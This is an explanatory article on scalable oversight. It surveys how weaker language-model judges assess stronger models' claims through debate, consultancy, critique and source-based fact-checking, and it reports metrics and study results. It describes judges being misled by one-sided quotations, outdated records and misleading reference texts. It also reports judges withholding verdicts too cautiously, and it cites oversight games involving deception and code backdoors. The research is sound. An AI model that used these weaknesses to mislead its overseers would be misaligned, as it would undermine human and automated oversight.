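# How weaker AI models judge the claims of stronger ones

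## What a weaker judge is asked to do

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems reliably as they become more capable than their supervisors. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the difficulty as giving good feedback on work that you can neither do nor check yourself, such as a long report on public policy. A common proposal is to give part of the supervising to a language model, called the judge, which reads what another model has produced and decides whether it is right. The judge is often less capable than the model whose claims it reads, which is then called the stronger model. LessWrong's *Scalable Oversight*, a page on a forum that many AI safety researchers use, mentions groups of weaker AIs supervising a stronger one in its definition.

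Developers build weaker models before stronger ones, so the best model available has no better model to check it. Its predecessors, or earlier versions from the same training run, have to do the checking. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the alignment research organisation Resolution, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the leading laboratories' plans rely on some version of this. Irving observed that a perfect future model could supervise the training of its predecessors, but developers have to work in the other direction, and nobody knows whether that succeeds. He also believes, without inside knowledge, that laboratories already train models on other models' verdicts for tasks that no program can check.

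Researchers can also use a weaker judge as a stand-in for a person judging a superhuman system. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used large language models (LLMs) in this role because they cost less than human judges and allow faster experiments. The analogy is loose because the stronger models in the study were far from superhuman at many things. Kenton and colleagues also call it a key uncertainty whether people could follow a superhuman system's arguments at all.

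### From human judges to model judges

The idea is older than the models researchers now use to test it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) ranked tasks by how hard they are for a human to supervise. In the easiest cases, a person can show the machine what to do. A simulated robot's backflip is harder to supervise because the person cannot perform it, though they can recognise a good attempt. Answers are harder still when their flaws are too subtle for the person to notice, so a second system has to point them out. Its criticisms may also have flaws that need criticism, and continuing this process leads to a debate. Two agents state their answers and then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner, with one agent's gain being the other's loss.

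To see what a limited judge could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program H that reads a question q and outputs true or false, in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the question. Alone, the program can settle only the questions it can compute itself, H(q). If a powerful model supplies a supporting answer x, the program can settle every question of the form ∃x H(q, x), "there is an x that passes the check". These questions make up the class NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to verify. If an opponent can then reply with any y, the program can settle questions of the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), "there is an x that passes the check for every y". If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, the program can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however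 long it takes.

Counting the primes below some enormous number shows how this works. One debater, Alice, states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the other debater, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half and Bob chooses again, until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. Apart from that test, the judge only has to add and subtract, so it never has to count the primes itself.

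That result assumes perfect play on both sides. With real debaters, the method depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat whether this holds in any given setting as an empirical question. In their own small experiment, the judge was an image classifier, and agents competed to convince it about a handwritten digit by revealing single pixels. The competition raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. They also suggested that models trained to predict human verdicts could judge most debates, to save human time. On their assumption that judging a debate is easier than debating, these models could be less capable than the debaters.

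Later researchers needed a way to test such schemes before superhuman systems existed. Kenton and colleagues recount that in 2022 Bowman and colleagues formalised Cotra's 2021 proposal under the name sandwiching. In sandwiching, the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people, and the less able group tries to use the model to match the more able one. Kenton and colleagues replaced the more able group with an answer key and the less able group with weaker language models, as earlier debate experiments had done.

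How far this kind of supervision can reach is still disputed. In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, at the ILIAD III conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that Yudkowsky expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions, and that Irving signalled strong disagreement. But Irving also told 80,000 Hours that no method now in use definitely works at scale.

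Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated how often weaker overseers succeed against a system rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. According to a summary by the research institute IAIFI, the estimates varied more than fivefold by task: 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about backdoors in code and 9.4% in a game called Wargames. The success rates were lower still against stronger systems.

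### The parts of a judgement

Suppose a stronger model has read a 60-page survey of a county's drinking water. The question is how many wells exceeded the legal limit for nitrates, and the model's answer, "eleven", is the claim. The survey is the source, the text the claim is supposed to agree with. Anything the model adds in support, such as a line quoted from one of the survey's tables, is the argument. The judge reads some or all of this and gives a verdict on whether the claim is correct. In many experiments, the judge instead picks one of two possible answers.

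Sometimes the judge receives a reference answer instead of the survey. A reference answer is a short statement of the right result, such as "fourteen", and the judge needs almost no understanding to see that eleven is not fourteen. With the survey, it has to find the right table and notice that a footnote adds three more wells, so a judge that does well with reference answers may still do badly with sources. The judge also has prior knowledge, which is whatever it believes from training before it sees the source or any argument, and this can influence the verdict either way. To measure how often the judge is right, researchers need a trusted label that the judge never sees. This is a verdict known to be right from an answer key, a program or an expert.

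### Information gaps and capability gaps

A judge that cannot open the survey faces an information gap, because the stronger model has read something the judge has not. Kenton and colleagues created such a gap with QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long articles. The stronger models could read the article, while the judge saw the question, two possible answers and any passages the stronger models chose to quote. The judge also had a tool that confirmed whether each passage came from the article. The 2018 pixel experiment had the same kind of gap.

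In a capability gap, both models see the same material, but the stronger one reasons better or knows more. An example from the same study uses GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The judge reads the whole problem, as the debaters do, but may still be unable to tell which of two worked solutions contains the error.

A genuine quotation can give the judge a fact it lacks, such as the number of wells, but not the ability to follow a long calculation. Results for judges that lack information therefore often don't hold for judges that lack reasoning ability. Kenton and colleagues found that debate usually helped judges when the article was hidden from them, but helped little or not at all when nothing was hidden. They also regard hiding the article as an artificial handicap, because they expect future systems to exceed people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, as well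 as in what they have read.

The gaps also differ in what an experimenter can measure. With a hidden article, the experimenter can give the same judge the article and see how well it might have done. The judge is called blind without the article and informed with it. A capability gap allows no such comparison, because the experimenter has nothing to hand over. The study uses GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, in both forms, once with a hidden article that explains the answer and once with no article. In ordinary use, the gaps tend to occur together. For example, an agent that has read a thousand files of code is probably also a better programmer than the model checking its work.

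### Four ways of putting a claim to the judge

In direct judging, the judge reads the question and the claim, sometimes with the source, and decides without help from a stronger model. Kenton and colleagues have the judge pick one of two answers, and use this as the baseline that more elaborate methods should beat.

In consultancy, one stronger model, the consultant, argues to the judge for one answer, and the judge can ask it questions. The experimenters may assign the answer or let the consultant choose it. The second version is called open consultancy.

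In debate, two stronger models argue for opposing answers, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it, before the judge decides. Kenton and colleagues ran three rounds by default, and in each round the debaters could read the transcript so far.

In critique, a critic examines another model's answer and tells the judge what, if anything, is wrong with it. The critic has no opposing answer to defend, and the model that wrote the answer does not have to reply.

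How informative a consultancy experiment is depends partly on who chooses the answer the consultant defends. Kenton and colleagues had their consultant argue once for the right answer and once for the wrong one on every question, to imitate a worst case in which training feedback does not distinguish between them. They concede that this probably makes consultancy an easy baseline for debate to beat. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it chose, which is closer to ordinary use.

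### Counting right and wrong verdicts

The judge calls each claim "correct" or "wrong", and the claim may in fact be either, so there are four possible outcomes. Each letter is the number of claims in that cell.

| | Judge passes the claim | Judge fails the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is correct | correct acceptance (a) | false rejection (b) |
| Claim is wrong | false acceptance (c) | correct rejection (d) |

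Many papers call one of these errors a "false positive", but which one depends on the class they treat as positive. If that class is "correct", a false positive is a wrong claim that the judge passed. If it is "mistaken", as it is for researchers building a detector of mistakes, a false positive is a correct text that the detector flagged. The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" are unambiguous.

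Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, (a + d) / (a + b + c + d). It makes a lenient judge look better than it is when most claims are correct, as they often are when the model making them is good. If 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, a judge that passes every answer scores 90% accuracy but catches none of the 100 wrong ones.

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of correct claims that the judge passes and the share of wrong claims that it fails: ½ × [a / (a + b) + d / (c + d)]. A judge that passes everything gets ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5, the same score that a judge flipping a coin gets on average.

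Macro-F1 is the plain average of two F1 scores, one for correct claims and one for wrong claims. For correct claims, F1 combines precision (the share of passed claims that are correct) with recall (the share of correct claims that the judge passes) and equals 2a / (2a + b + c). For wrong claims, it equals 2d / (2d + b + c).

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between verdict and truth when each is coded as 0 or 1:

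(ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the verdicts carry no information about the truth. If a judge passes every claim, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which researchers report as 0 by convention.

Compare that judge with a selective one that passes 90% of correct claims and fails 70% of wrong ones:

| | Passes everything; 900 of 1,000 correct | Selective judge; 900 of 1,000 correct | Selective judge; 500 of 1,000 correct |
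|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

Plain accuracy ranks the useless judge above the selective one. Balanced accuracy stays at 0.80 for the selective judge whatever the mix of claims, because it depends only on the share of correct answers the judge passes and the share of incorrect answers it fails. Macro-F1 and the Matthews coefficient both rise when the mix becomes even, although the judge has not changed, so comparing them across datasets with different mixes is risky. Unlike balanced accuracy, though, they reflect how many of the judge's rejections are wrong. When 900 of the 1,000 answers are correct, the selective judge fails 160 answers, and 90 of those, more than half, are correct. Estimating the true share of correct answers from its verdicts therefore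 requires correcting for its errors.

When models choose what to claim, they seldom make right and wrong claims equally often. In Kenton and colleagues' open consultancy, the consultant chose the right answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the text questions without one and 71% of the questions with images. A judge that always agreed would have had those same accuracies, but a balanced accuracy of only 50% in each case. Accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal when experimenters assign right and wrong answers equally often, as in the same study's ordinary consultancy. For the open version, Kenton and colleagues also report the judge's accuracy separately for the consultant's right and wrong choices, and the average of those two figures is the balanced accuracy.

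## Checking a claim against a source the judge can read

Checking a claim against a source takes several steps, and a mistake at any step can produce a wrong verdict, even when the judge has the right passage.

### From an answer to a verdict

An answer usually makes several claims, some right and some wrong, so the checker first splits it into statements to test one at a time. It then searches the source for the passages that bear on each statement. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses the invented claim "The founder of Acme was born in France" to show why this search can be difficult. Checking the claim takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The claim mentions neither Mira nor Alder, so a search for its words can easily miss one of the passages.

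Their checker runs two searches, one that matches words and one that compares texts by meaning. It merges the results, a second model ranks them, and at most eight passages go to the judge. This bundle is the packet. The judge marks each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither, and something then has to turn the marks into one verdict. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, leave that last step to a program with a fixed rule:

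| | Some finding contradicts the claim | No finding contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Some finding supports the claim | conflicting evidence, unless something in the sources resolves it | supported |
| No finding supports it | refuted | no verdict, scored as "not enough information" |

The rule depends on accurate findings. None of the three Acme passages supports the claim by itself, so a checker that requires one fully supporting passage will fail a correct claim. Splitting claims into smaller parts also introduces errors. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) had a model break each claim into subclaims and mark each one as supported, refuted, mixed or lacking evidence. When those marks alone decided the verdict, accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence fell from 0.78 to 0.39.

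A case from RAGTruth, a collection of AI answers in which people have marked the errors, shows why it matters that the judge can read the source. Someone wanted to know what homeowners typically pay to build another storey onto their home. The assistant found three passages but replied that they gave no way to determine the cost. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave a judge this reply three times without the passages, and it found no error each time. With the passages, the same judge flagged the reply, because the first passage gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly rising to $400 or $500.

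A blind judge can't detect the error from the wording of the reply. If the passages had contained no prices, the same reply would have been correct, and the judge would have received the same text. The judge has to give the same verdict in both situations, so it must be wrong in one of them. Better reasoning can't prevent this, and prior knowledge helps only sometimes, when the claim is about the world in general rather than what a particular passage contains.

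### How much the source adds

Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested how far this argument holds in practice on seven public datasets, changing only what the judge could see. The blind judge read the output and, in some datasets, the question or earlier dialogue. The informed judge received the same prompt with the source added. Besides RAGTruth, the datasets cover news summaries (FRANK), translations (WMT-MQM), answers with invented content (HaluEval), claims with human labels (LLM-AggreFact), instructions whose requirements a program can check (IFEval) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The source therefore ranges from a news article to the instruction a model was supposed to follow.

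Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact with and without the source document. Without it, their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587, barely above chance. With it, their balanced accuracy was between 0.775 and 0.795. The best and worst judges without the source differed by only 0.022, even though Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini Flash. Showing Gemini Flash the source improved its balanced accuracy by about 0.2.

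The RAGTruth results have the same pattern, but the score here is F1 for identifying erroneous text. It is based on the character overlap between the text the judge quotes and the text the annotators marked.

| Judge | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

Opus did worse as a judge without the source than Gemini did with it. But when the judges had the source, Opus was clearly the best of the three, so capability did matter on this task under that condition. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that three judges are too few to establish how well a judge could do without the source.

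Much of the benefit comes from fewer false rejections. On FRANK, without the article, the judge flagged 93% of the wrong sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the wrong sentences and 31% of the correct ones. On LLM-AggreFact, access to the source cut false rejections from 43% to 15%.

Indiscriminate flagging also makes it hard to count how many errors a judge finds when it can't see the source. On RAGTruth, such judges flagged 73–80% of the text in answers that contained no errors. When a judge got credit for any complaint that quoted the faulty words, having the source made little difference (95% of errors found without it, 92% with it). When a small model instead checked whether the complaint identified the actual error, the share found rose from 65% without the source to 91% with it. The balanced accuracies on LLM-AggreFact avoid this problem because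 they come from comparing verdicts directly with human labels.

The source did not help on every task. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogues, and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents, where the documents seemed too long for the judge to use. On translations out of English, the share of errors the judge found fell by 7 to 11 points when it had the source.

Kumar and colleagues derived many predictions from cybernetics, the theory of how systems regulate themselves, and recorded them with numerical thresholds before each run. The records are in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm that the predictions came first. Of the 81 predictions tested, 50 went in the predicted direction but only 32 met their threshold, so the measurements are better founded than the theory used to explain them.

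### Which material helps and which misleads

Kumar and colleagues tried giving several kinds of extra material to a judge, usually Gemini Flash.

They first swapped the true source for one belonging to another item of the same type and length. The share of errors found rose from 61% to 76%, but complaints about error-free answers rose too, from 12.4 to 20.9 per answer. The judge was simply flagging more text, and some of the extra flags happened to land on real errors. With the true source, it found 92% of the errors and made 7.5 unfounded complaints per answer. (These counts are high partly because the researchers pooled the complaints from three runs.)

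Irrelevant documents did much less damage when the true source was among them. The share of errors found fell from 92% with no irrelevant documents to 90% with two, 89% with five and 87% with ten.

A correct reference summary did more harm. FRANK has a human-written summary of each article, and many evaluation pipelines hold something similar.

| What the judge reads besides the summary under review | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged |
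|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

Giving the judge the reference summary along with the article removed 82% of the gain in precision that came from providing the article. This is likely because two good summaries of the same article select different facts. A sentence can be faithful to the article but have no counterpart in the reference, and the judge then reports it as unsupported. Comparing two short texts may also be easier than finding the right passage in a long one, which would explain why the judge relied on the reference even when it had the article. Kumar and colleagues offer this interpretation but did not test it.

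The result does not carry over to questions with a single right answer. On HaluEval's question-answering items, the judge scored 0.645 with only the question and answer, 0.852 when also given the source text, and 0.919 when given the reference answer instead of the source. Part of the reference answer's advantage is that a correct answer simply repeats it. But the judge also caught slightly more wrong answers with it, 88% against 85%. A reference answer helps when it is the only acceptable answer and the judge accepts it. The judge is less certain to do so when the reference contradicts its prior knowledge.

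The question can also mislead the judge. When Gemini Flash saw the question and the answer but no source, it flagged 54% of the correct answers. It flagged 20% when it saw only the answer, and 15% with the source. Kumar and colleagues had predicted that removing the question would make a blind judge worse. They suggest that the question prompts the judge to produce its own answer and judge the given one against it. The prompts with and without the question also differed in wording, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause.

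A judge can find nearly as many errors when it reads only a small part of the source. For 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues kept only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text. The judge still found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source. However, unfounded complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the test missed the threshold set for it. A stronger model quoting the source to defend its own claim might also choose sentences that favour it, rather than those nearest to the claim.

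Changes of format had mixed results. When the researchers numbered the source sentences and required the judge to cite one for each complaint, unfounded complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88, and the judge still found almost as many errors. Asking the judge to restate a long source in its own words before judging lowered its accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most of the restatements were faithful.

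The checker can also be much smaller than a chat model. Kumar and colleagues built one from an entailment model, which only estimates whether one text follows from another, and arranged its results in a graph linking claims to evidence. On RAGTruth, it found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for Gemini Flash, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But when summaries paraphrased their source, it wrongly flagged 92% of the correct ones.

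### When a system acts on the verdict

In many systems, the model that wrote an answer revises it using the judge's criticisms. Kumar and colleagues tested this process with small open models writing the answers and Gemini Flash judging them. The table gives the percentage of requirements met (IFEval) or answers correct (the other two benchmarks) after one revision, as scored by a program.

| Feedback | IFEval | HaluEval questions | GSM8K |
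|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84 | 77 | 88 |
| Blind judge | 70 | 73 | 85 |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87 | 74 | 69 |
| Informed judge | 88 | 78 | 86 |
| List of actual failures from the program | 90 | 81 | 91 |

On IFEval, the blind judge's reports did more harm than telling the model to revise without a report. The model fixed about as many requirements in either case (90 and 98), but after a blind report it broke 331 that it had already met, compared with 56 without one. In a three-round test, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%. The blind judge in this test was an extreme case because it had not seen the instruction. When the judge could see the user's request and only the detailed requirements were hidden, the share still fell by 8 points.

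The results on the other two datasets are less clear. On HaluEval, the blind judge did about as badly as the bare instruction to revise. On GSM8K, the bare instruction did worst, apparently because a finished calculation gives the model nothing new to consult, so it changes correct answers. The informed Gemini judge hardly helped on either dataset, but an informed Claude Haiku judge improved results on all three, by 7, 16 and 6 points. The benefit of informed feedback therefore depended on which model gave it, but blind feedback was harmful with either judge.

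### Errors that remain when the passages are in front of the judge

A judge that can read a source still makes mistakes, sometimes because the search missed the right passage and sometimes because the judge misread it. Overall accuracy does not distinguish the two, so in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček and colleagues followed the evidence from the search to the final verdict. They used 293 claims from three datasets: FEVER and FEVER 2.0, whose claims can be checked against Wikipedia, and AVeriTeC, which contains real claims that professional fact-checkers have investigated. The judge was Qwen 3.5 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters.

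In one condition, each search covered only a small store of passages that human annotators had selected as evidence, so finding the right ones was easy. A single search returned the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still gave the wrong verdict on 62 of the 228, and in 56 of those cases the judge had received the complete evidence.

One of the errors concerns a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to their country's prosperity. The search found the sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, and it marked the passage as contradicting the claim, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. A program then looked for a supporting passage, found none, and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

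The program in that example applies four validation rules and changes any verdict that breaks one to "not enough information". The rules are meant to stop the system from giving verdicts it cannot support, and the researchers measured the drawbacks of applying them.

| Rule | Verdicts changed | Correct verdicts lost | Correct verdicts gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one passage must point the same way as the verdict | 9 | 3 | 1 |
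| If the claim reports what somebody said, the passages must establish who said it, what and when | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| "Conflicting evidence" needs passages on both sides, and the reverse | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| "Supported" needs evidence for the whole claim | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other nine changes replaced one wrong verdict with another. The rules made almost no difference on the Wikipedia claims, but they reduced the number of correct verdicts on the 100 AVeriTeC claims from 71 to 65, one fewer than answering "refuted" every time would have produced.

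Most of the loss came from the rule about reported statements. The rule is triggered by words such as "said" and "declared", but it also matched claims that didn't report anyone's words. One was about the first coronavirus case that "had been declared" in a Wisconsin county. In another, "35% of revenue goes to states", the program treated "states" as a verb. This defect is specific to one system and can be fixed, but the overall accuracy figure didn't reveal it. The final verdicts alone made the judge look too cautious, when in many cases it had decided correctly and a rule had reversed its decision.

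Apart from the effect of the rules, the judge itself was sometimes too cautious. Of the claims with complete evidence and a definite reference label, 33 ended as "not enough information", 18 because of the rules and 15 because of the judge. For example, when a passage called *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a science-fiction film, the judge did not conclude that the film was not horror. It also declined to refute claims that, according to the evidence, came from satirical websites, and in other cases it did not do a simple division. These may not all be errors, because the annotators had accepted inferences that a stricter reader might not.

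Other judges were also cautious and inconsistent. Pavlíček and colleagues gave the same packets to ten judges from eight model families. Every judge answered "not enough information" on some of the 215 claims labelled supported or refuted, from 17 claims for the 9B model to 82 for the most hesitant judge. The researchers had not checked that these packets were complete, so some of that hesitation may have been justified. Eight of the ten judges also made the Labor Day mistake of giving a verdict that contradicted their own marks on the passages. This happened 27 times, and in 19 of those cases the marks pointed to the right answer. A program that derived the verdict from the marks would have got those 19 right, whereas the existing rule could only withhold a verdict.

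In the other condition, the same judge had to work with full collections, either about 20 million Wikipedia passages or all the archived web pages for an AVeriTeC claim. Accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. The AVeriTeC drop also reflects a change in the evidence, from annotators' short answers to raw web pages.

The judge did about as well as before on the Wikipedia claims for which annotators had identified evidence. Almost all of the drop in accuracy came from claims labelled "not enough information", where it was right on 14 of 65, down from 49. The small stores often held nothing about the subject of such a claim, but the full collection held related text, and the judge usually ruled from it that the claim was supported or refuted. The researchers did not check whether some of those rulings were justified, so a few of the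 labels may be wrong.

More elaborate searching did not make up the difference. An agent that chose its own searches used eight to eleven model calls per claim, compared with about one for the single search, and delivered complete evidence for fewer claims. On another 714 Wikipedia claims, it scored 1.5 points lower than the single search, with a 95% interval from 5.2 points lower to 2.1 higher. Gains of a few points are hard to detect here. When the researchers sent the 9B judge the same 293 requests a second time, it changed its verdict on 20.

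### Larger judges, repeated votes and extra roles

If the judge already has the passages it needs, the natural remedy is to improve how it reads them. In the fixed-evidence study, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the search step and compared several ways of using more computation to read the evidence. Each of 300 AVeriTeC claims came with the annotators' evidence mixed with passages written for other claims. The set had 105 supported claims, 105 refuted claims, 45 with too little evidence and 45 with conflicting evidence.

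One option was a larger judge, and another was a majority vote over five readings by the 9B judge, with the passages in a different order each time. The most elaborate option was a procedure called the Tribunal. Two roles propose findings for or against the claim, each backed by a quotation, and a program confirms that the quotation exists. An auditor then reads the quotation without being told what it is meant to prove. The program accepts a finding only if the auditor interprets the quotation the same way as the proposer and none of the program's rules blocks the inference.

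| Procedure | Correct verdicts of 300 | Claims decided | Share of those decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B judge | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B judge | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B judge | 157 | 159 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B judge | 99 | 79 | 72% |
| Vote over five 9B readings | 196 | 212 | 77% |
| Tribunal of 9B models | 164 | 166 | 78% |

The smallest judge, the 9B model, was the most accurate single judge. The 27B model was right slightly more often when it gave a verdict, but it gave one on far fewer claims. One claim named two men who received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The packet described the attack and the sentences but did not name the men. The 9B judge accepted this as the same event, as the annotators had, but the 27B judge answered "not enough information".

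That reading is strict but reasonable, since the prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim. The result shows that replacing a judge with a larger one can lower the number of correct verdicts. A system that passes only claims marked "supported" would have passed 72 of the 105 supported claims with the 9B judge and 44 with the 27B judge, wrongly rejecting the rest. The result does not show that small models read better, because the researchers developed the prompt with the 9B model, ran every model in compressed form with its reasoning mode off, and did not try a prompt suited to the larger models.

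On its own, the Tribunal did worse than the 9B judge because it reached no verdict on almost half the claims. It did better as a second stage that replaced the judge's verdict whenever it reached one of its own. That combination got 195 claims right, about as many as the five-reading vote, at a similar cost. In the six versions the researchers tried, the Tribunal also overturned about four or five of every hundred correct verdicts from the judge. Changing the auditor affected the outcome more than changing the models that proposed findings, which made little difference. Using an auditor from another model family did not make the errors more independent, since the Gemma and 27B Qwen judges tended to fail on the same claims.

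The researchers then removed the annotated evidence and left only the passages written for other claims. A careful judge should decline to decide on most of the claims in this setting. The 9B judge still decided on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B judge on 21. The 9B Tribunal decided on 38, or 25 when the auditor was the 27B model.

Between 63% and 81% of these verdicts matched the reference label, perhaps because a passage happened to be relevant or because the model could answer correctly without one. Others were unfounded. For the claim "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals", the packet included a passage about a different story from a prank website called React 365. Both proposers quoted it as evidence against the claim, the 9B auditor agreed, and the Tribunal ruled "refuted". The quotation was genuine, so the program's check could not catch the mistake.

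### Evidence on both sides

When a claim has good evidence both for and against it, the right verdict is "conflicting". Xu calls it a cherry-pick override when a judge could have chosen that verdict but ruled one way instead. Further searching cannot prevent this error, because the judge already has the evidence for both sides. For example, the evidence on the claim "face masks cause hypoxia" (a shortage of oxygen) refutes it for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models ruled the claim "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96.

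Xu gave four recent models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4) the annotators' evidence for 150 AVeriTeC claims labelled "conflicting". Each model gave a one-sided verdict on between 21.3% and 48.0% of the claims. On a second set, which Xu took from pairs of opposing Wikipedia passages, the range was 24.0–38.0%. gpt-oss-120b had the highest rate on AVeriTeC and the lowest on the second set.

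The prompt had pushed the judges strongly towards the "conflicting" verdict. It explained when to use that verdict, told them not to treat mixed evidence as a refutation, and gave three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". With a neutral prompt that only named the four possible verdicts, the judges ruled for or against 59–64% of the AVeriTeC claims.

The judges may not have overlooked the other side. Xu later asked them, in a fresh conversation, whether the same evidence was materially two-sided. The two models whose answers met validity conditions set in advance answered yes on about two-thirds of the claims where they had wrongly ruled one way, and on less than 12% of the claims where a one-sided ruling had been correct. The models could recognise the conflict when asked about it directly, but because the question came in a separate conversation, the test does not show that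 they had recognised it while giving the verdict.

Raising the confidence required for a verdict did not separate these errors from correct rulings, because the judges were confident in both. Asking judges to break the claim into parts before ruling lowered the error rate for three of the four models, but it corrected only about half of the affected claims. For the strongest judge, most of that improvement came with an increase in another error, calling one-sided evidence conflicting.

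Judges made a similar mistake when there was too little evidence. The three-model panel ruled one way or the other on 17% of the AVeriTeC claims labelled "not enough evidence", close to its 19% on conflicting ones. This seems at odds with the studies by Pavlíček and colleagues, in which judges often declined to rule on claims they should have decided. However, the models and prompts differed, and a judge can make both errors on different claims. A test needs both decidable and undecidable claims to detect both errors. The labels are also in some doubt, because nobody has independently confirmed how reliable AVeriTeC's "conflicting" category is. Xu began such a check but did not complete it.

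### Sources that are out of date

A claim can agree with its source and still be wrong because a newer document has replaced that source. Organisations often keep a record of these replacements, which a judge can consult. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) examines what happens when the record has gaps.

The researchers used technical standards for the internet, known as RFCs, whose publisher lists every replacement. For each of 48 replacements, they wrote an answer that wrongly cited the old document after its successor had appeared. They also wrote three correct answers for comparison. One cited the successor, and another cited the old document as of a date before the replacement. The third cited an older document that a newer one had updated but not replaced, to detect judges that object to any document with a newer related one. The judge saw the titles,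 dates and summaries of both documents, but no sentence announcing the replacement. It was credited with catching an error only if it gave the replacement as its reason.

When the record was correct, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. A simple program that looks up the record would have caught all 48, so using a language model didn't improve detection. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, which made 24 outdated documents appear to be in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

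| Judge | Texts only | Record reads "in force" | Record reads "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. The decline recurred when the researchers deleted a different random half of the entries, although the two halves overlapped. The phrase "no replacement recorded", though literally true, did not restore the lost catches. A judge that relies on the record in this way passes the same errors that a lookup would miss, which are the ones a second check is supposed to find.

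The warning brought three of the four judges back to about their text-only level, but their false alarms returned too. Given the record without the warning, GPT-5.5 had wrongly objected to none of the 48 documents that were merely updated. With the warning, it objected to eight, as many as with the texts alone. The record was correct about all of those documents, so the judge was apparently ignoring it again rather than weighing it against the texts.

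The text-only judgements may also rest on how similar two documents look, which is a rough cue. Every updated document that the judges wrongly reported as replaced had almost the same title as the newer document, and the errors were more common when the summaries also overlapped. Similarity is often good evidence of replacement among these standards, though, and a few of these errors are arguable because the update introduced a new version of the protocol.

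The judge made no comment on most of the errors it missed. The list of permitted reasons had not included a conflict between the record and the texts, so Shah and colleagues added that reason in a later exploratory run. Gemini then reported a conflict for 14 of the 24 errors, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none.

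## Judging from quotations when the source is hidden

Sometimes a judge cannot read the source because it is too long or only the stronger model has access to it. The stronger model can quote the parts that matter, and a program can check the quotations. Until 2024, researchers tested debate between language models mainly this way.

### How a program checks quotations

These studies usually use QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used QuALITY's science-fiction stories because a judge is unlikely to know the plots. They paired each right answer with the wrong answer that human readers had found most tempting.

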